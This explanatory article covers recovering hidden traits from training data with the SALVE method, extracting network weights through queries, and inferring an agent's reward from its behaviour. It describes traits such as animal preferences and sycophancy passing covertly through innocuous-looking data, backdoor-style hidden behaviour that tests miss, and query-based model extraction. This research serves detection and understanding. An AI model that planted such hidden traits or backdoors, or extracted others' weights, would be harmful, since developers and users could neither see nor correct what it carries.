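In subliminal learning, a trait passes from one language model to another through training data that do not visibly express it. For example, a "teacher" model instructed to love cats writes lists of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers becomes more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (September 2026), Hu, Koyejo and Potts tried to recover the teacher's instruction from the numbers and put it into words, so that a developer could notice the trait before training a student. Most prompt recovery relies on answers that echo the prompt, but here the answers contain no words.

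### An instruction behind lists of numbers

The teacher was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with a system prompt that told it to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls. The researchers asked it to continue short number sequences, discarded badly formatted answers and kept 10,000 examples for each animal. They then looked for the system prompt under which the same model, with its weights unchanged, was most likely to write those answers. They measured fit by the loss, the average negative log-probability of the tokens in the answers, so lower is better. As the previous section explained, the original prompt would fit best if the answers were unlimited and unfiltered.

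The SALVE method first uses gradient descent to find a soft prompt, a set of 128 vectors that replace the system prompt's token embeddings and don't have to match real words. It then prompts the model to repeat its system prompt, and the model often outputs a description of the soft prompt in ordinary language. Sometimes the model outputs only a stock phrase such as "You are a helpful assistant", so SALVE builds the text one sentence at a time. In each of 12 rounds, it samples 16 next sentences for each of four drafts, tests every extended draft as a real system prompt on 256 training examples, and keeps the four with the lowest loss. A run takes about an hour and a half on one graphics card.

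Each method had five runs per animal. A recovered prompt counted as naming the animal if it contained the animal's name or a synonym such as "kitten".

| System prompt | Loss | Prompts that name the animal | How often the model then names it as its favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original | 0.410 | – | 98% |
| From SALVE | 0.437 | 18 of 20 | 88% |
| From LARGO, an earlier method that also verbalizes soft prompts | 0.445 | 17 of 20 | 80% |
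| From GBDA, which searches over tokens directly | 0.452 | 0 of 20 | 9% |
| From GPT-5.4-mini, after many rounds of guesses and scores | 0.551 | 0 of 20 | 9% |
| None | 0.523 | – | 4% |

GBDA's prompts fit the numbers almost as well as SALVE's, but they are gibberish and hardly change the model's favourite animal. A low loss is therefore not enough to identify the instruction. SALVE's prompts are readable because a language model wrote them, much as the penalty on unnatural images made reconstructed photographs look smooth. The animal must come from the numbers, because the same model and method produce prompts about different animals for different datasets. The animal can still be wrong, as when LARGO's best-fitting prompt for the owl data described a passion for cats.

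The researchers also told a teacher to use only numbers made of the digits 6 and 7, an instruction that anyone can see in the data. GPT-5.4-mini recovered this one in all five runs.

### Where the text misses the trait

SALVE did much worse when the trait did not come from a prompt. Hu and colleagues gave other teachers a favourite animal by adding a learned vector to their hidden states, a technique called steering. Only 22 of 108 runs then produced a prompt that named the animal. In another 36, the search tried a text that named the animal but selected a different one with a lower loss, so a more thorough search would not have helped. The count of 22 also overstates SALVE's success, because any mention of the animal counts. One successful "dog" prompt is a request for a sentence containing the words dog, cat, owner, park and play, which would also have counted as a successful "cat" prompt.

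Another test used real preference data, which consist of pairs of answers with a label for the better one. From 740,000 pairs, the researchers selected the 25,000 for which a sycophantic system prompt most increased a model's preference for the answer labelled better. Training on these pairs makes models more sycophantic, although the pairs appear unrelated to sycophancy. The researchers ran SALVE three times on each of five models. Claude Sonnet 5 then read each recovered prompt and made five guesses about how the training would change a model, and a second call to Claude judged whether any guess was right. The researchers repeated the guessing and judging ten times per prompt.

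Ten of the 15 prompts led to a correct guess at least 60% of the time, and the other five at most 10% of the time. One of those five asked for mean answers, which is close to the opposite of sycophancy. The scoring is also lenient. One run on randomly selected pairs returned an empty prompt, and Claude still guessed sycophancy in four of ten attempts. The other prompts from random pairs scored 10% or less, so the method does detect a real signal, but a score of 40% would be weak evidence that a prompt describes sycophancy.

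SALVE can find a trait that testing the student would miss. Two Llama models showed almost no change after ordinary training on numbers their teachers generated, yet SALVE reliably identified the teachers' preferred animal from the same data. The preference appeared in these students when the researchers added 16 random tokens to the system prompt or trained only the token embeddings. However, except for the random controls, they built every dataset to contain a trait. Nobody knows how often SALVE would find a trait that had entered ordinary training data by accident.

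### From complete behaviour to weights

SALVE needs a copy of the model's weights. An outsider can sometimes recover the weights from queries, except for changes that never affect the output, which no query can detect. For example, swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the network's function. In a ReLU network, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number doesn't change the function either, so 2 ReLU(3x) and 3 ReLU(2x) both equal 6 ReLU(x).

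Goldfeder, Roets and colleagues (2024), in *Sequencing the Neurome*, trained a group of candidate networks on a hidden network's answers to the queries made so far. They then adjusted random inputs by gradient descent until the candidates disagreed about them as much as possible, queried the hidden network with those inputs, and repeated the process. For an MNIST classifier with about 100,000 parameters, 550,000 queries were enough to recover every parameter to within 0.000054, after allowing for the network's symmetries. Their largest network had 1.6 million parameters and took 5.5 million queries, with a maximum error of 0.000092.

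These results depend on knowing the architecture and assuming that the network started from standard random weights and was trained by gradient descent. The method sometimes failed when layers narrowed too quickly or too slowly, and it did poorly on networks that narrow and then widen again. Some weights cannot be recovered even in principle, such as the incoming weights of a neuron that never switches on.

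Each query in those experiments returned all the output scores. In *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) used only the predicted label and report extracting ReLU networks with up to 100,000 parameters in several hours on one processor core. But the number of queries grows in proportion to 2ⁿ for n neurons, and the computation grows even faster, so most of those parameters presumably belonged to a few neurons with thousands of inputs each.

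Chen and colleagues recover the score only up to a positive constant, since doubling every score leaves the labels unchanged. Labels can leave even more undetermined. The networks

ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) and ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(−x)

are both positive exactly when x is positive, so they give every input the same label, although neither is a constant multiple of the other. Chen and colleagues' attack gets its information from points on the boundary between the two labels. In this example the boundary is a single point, which reveals almost nothing about the slopes on either side.

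### Two functions that pass the same tests

Real observers see only finitely many outputs, and these never determine a function without further assumptions. Compare

f(x) = x

g(x) = x + 1000 [ReLU(x − 3) − 2 ReLU(x − 3.5) + ReLU(x − 4)]

The part in brackets is 0 except between 3 and 4, where it forms a small triangular bump.

| x | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 | 5 |
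| g(x) | 2 | 3 | 503.5 | 4 | 5 |

Someone who tests every whole number from minus a million to a million will find no difference between f and g. Testing 3.5 exposes this g, but another function could have a narrower bump somewhere else, and the designer of a backdoor would add one deliberately.

A network with five hidden neurons can compute either function, so knowing the architecture would not rule out g. Goldfeder and colleagues can largely ignore such functions because training from small random weights is very unlikely to produce a sharp bump like this one. That assumption could fail badly for a hand-designed network.

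Random tests can give a weaker guarantee, that a candidate is probably right on most inputs, as they did for Marzari and colleagues' boxes. Far more candidates could pass by luck here, because a network with 100,000 parameters of 32 bits each has up to 2³²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible settings. With that many settings, about 221 million random tests are enough to make it extremely unlikely that any setting with an error rate above 1% passes them all. The tests don't show how to find a setting that passes, and the guarantee still allows errors on up to 1% of inputs and doesn't cover inputs from a different source.

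The number of tests needed also depends on the kind of system that produced the behaviour. *The sample complexity of computational inverse problems*, a 2026 blog post, points out that for some kinds the number grows exponentially with the system's size, whatever fitting method is used.

### Does Rice's theorem make the problem unsolvable?

People sometimes cite Rice's theorem, from the 1950s, as a reason to think that no general method can work out what a program does. The theorem covers any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as accepting at least one input. For any such property, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

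To prove this example, we take any program P and write a new program that ignores its input, runs P, and accepts if P finishes. The new program accepts at least one input exactly when P finishes. An algorithm that could decide whether a program accepts at least one input could therefore also decide whether a program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

Gurushankar and Grover (2021), in *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*, applied Rice's theorem to networks, including models of the brain. They define reverse engineering a network as being able to state the smallest set of changes to its nodes that would give it some desired behaviour. If the network already has that behaviour, the smallest set is empty. A method that always found the smallest set could therefore decide whether any given network has the behaviour, which is impossible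 by Rice's theorem.

However, Gurushankar and Grover's proof needs nodes that can store infinitely many values, such as any fraction, and a network with no limit on how long it can run. Such a network can imitate any computer program. They also prove that if each node can store only finitely many values, the network is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of possible states.

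The image classifiers in earlier sections are simpler still, because they always stop after a fixed number of layers. There are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible 784-pixel images with 256 shades of grey, so an algorithm could in principle run the network on all of them. If the pixels can be any real numbers between 0 and 1, a ReLU network still has finitely many affine pieces, and linear programming can check each one. Questions about which outputs such a network can produce are therefore decidable, though answering them may take far too long. Rice's theorem could become relevant again for a language model that runs indefinitely with unlimited external memory.

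### Many rewards for one policy

Someone can know exactly what an agent does in every situation and still not know its objective. In reinforcement learning, an agent in some state chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. A policy specifies the action for each state, and an optimal policy maximizes the total discounted reward. Discounting multiplies a reward t steps in the future by γᵗ, where γ is below 1. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) studied the reverse task of finding a reward that makes an observed policy optimal.

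A reward of 0 everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any observed behaviour and is useless as an explanation. Ng and Russell therefore added a preference for simple rewards. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that they used a penalty that favours rewards of 0 in all but a few states.

Useful rewards are ambiguous too. Suppose an agent can be in state A or state B, and at each step it can stay or move to the other state. It gets 2 for staying in B and 0 for anything else, and γ is ½. Its best policy is to go to B and stay there. Now choose any number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every step from s to s′. With Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 8, the rewards become:

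| Action | Original reward | Added term | New reward | Original total | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Move from A to B | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Stay in B | 2 | −4 | −2 | 4 | −4 |
| Move from B to A | 0 | −8 | −8 | 1 | −7 |

The last two columns include all later rewards, assuming the agent acts optimally after this step. In both, moving is better in A and staying is better in B, so the two rewards have the same best policy. But they suggest very different motives. Under the first, the agent is rewarded for being in B. Under the second, it is rewarded for arriving in B but penalised for being there, and it stays only because leaving would be worse.

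The reason is that the added terms cancel along any path. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the calculation. Starting from s₀, the terms add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

which depends only on the starting state. The potentials must be bounded, so that the leftover term shrinks to 0. The agent cannot profit by going round in circles either. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that single steps in a loop can still earn extra reward, as the move from A to B does here. The move back costs 8, or 4 after discounting, which cancels the gain. A flat bonus of 10 for arriving in B, with no matching deduction for leaving, would make endless movement between A and B the best policy.

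Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding such terms does not change the best policy in any environment. The only other kind of change that preserves the best policy in every environment is multiplying all rewards by a positive number. Far more rewards fit the agent's behaviour in a single environment. For example, changing the reward for leaving B from 0 to −50 makes no difference here because the agent never leaves, but it could matter in an environment that sometimes forces the agent out.

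Observing the agent in several environments can remove some of the ambiguity about its reward. Its mistakes can help too. If the agent chooses better actions more often but not always, how often it chooses them also shows how much better they are. Yet *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that even then behaviour doesn't reveal potentials, because they shift the values of all actions in a state by the same amount. It also gives a general account of how combining different sources of data narrows down the reward.

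Ambiguity about potentials is harmless if the recovered reward is only used to choose actions with the same discount factor, but it matters if someone reads the reward as a description of what the agent likes.

### Goals or mistakes?

So far, the agent has been either optimal or randomly imperfect. People make systematic mistakes, so an observer has to infer both what they want and how they turn wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the second part a planner, a function that takes a reward and produces a policy. Any reward is compatible with any policy if the planner is free to vary. Four explanations of the agent that goes to B and stays there are:

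| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| 2 for staying in B | Chooses the best policy |
| −2 for staying in B | Chooses the worst policy |
| 0 everywhere | Goes to B and stays there, whatever the reward |
| 1 for each action the agent actually takes, 0 for others | Maximizes the next reward and ignores the future |

More observations cannot show which of the four explanations is right, because they all predict the same behaviour in every state. Acting on the wrong one could be disastrous. For example, an assistant that believed the second explanation would keep the agent away from B.

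Choosing the simplest explanation does not reliably identify the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward. Running any pair that explains a policy produces that policy, and a few more instructions turn the policy into the third or fourth kind of explanation in the table, so those explanations are never much longer than the shortest one. Reversing both the reward and the planner also takes only a few instructions, so an explanation and its opposite have nearly the same length.

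They argue that the true explanation of a human being is probably much longer, because it has to describe human biases precisely. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include such details and settle what counts as a mistake, which people disagree about across cultures and even with themselves.

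The argument about opposites is the more convincing of the two. A preference for simplicity usually halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit, so even a 20-bit difference would favour the shorter explanation by about a million to one. But "choose the worst" is about as short as "choose the best", and nothing guarantees that any small difference favours the truth. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the true explanation is much longer, and they support this with examples. They acknowledge that program length depends on the programming language, and that a contrived language could make the true explanation the shortest.

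One proposed solution is to add normative assumptions about what a sensible goal or a normal mistake looks like. People must already share some of these, since they often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that people choose better actions more often, with random errors. This fails when someone repeats the same mistake, because the method treats the mistake as a preference. Other researchers model particular biases, such as giving too much weight to the near future, and infer them together with the goal. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out how far real behaviour can depart from each standard assumption before the inferred reward becomes misleading.

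Asking people what they want gives an observer another kind of data, but their answers are also behaviour. The observer still has to assume that people usually know what they want and say so honestly. This assumption is reasonable and rules out most of the absurd explanations, but it does not come from the observations. Looking inside an agent could also rule out some explanations, for example by showing that it compares future outcomes before it acts. That evidence alone would not settle whether to describe the comparison as maximizing a reward or minimizing its opposite.

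Searching for the teacher's prompt was easier than inferring a person's objective because the researchers knew the equivalent of the planner. The teacher's weights determine how a prompt turns into behaviour, and SALVE used exactly those weights, so only the prompt was unknown. Nobody has a model of human planning that is nearly as accurate. SALVE usually failed to name the trait when steering, rather than a prompt, had produced it.
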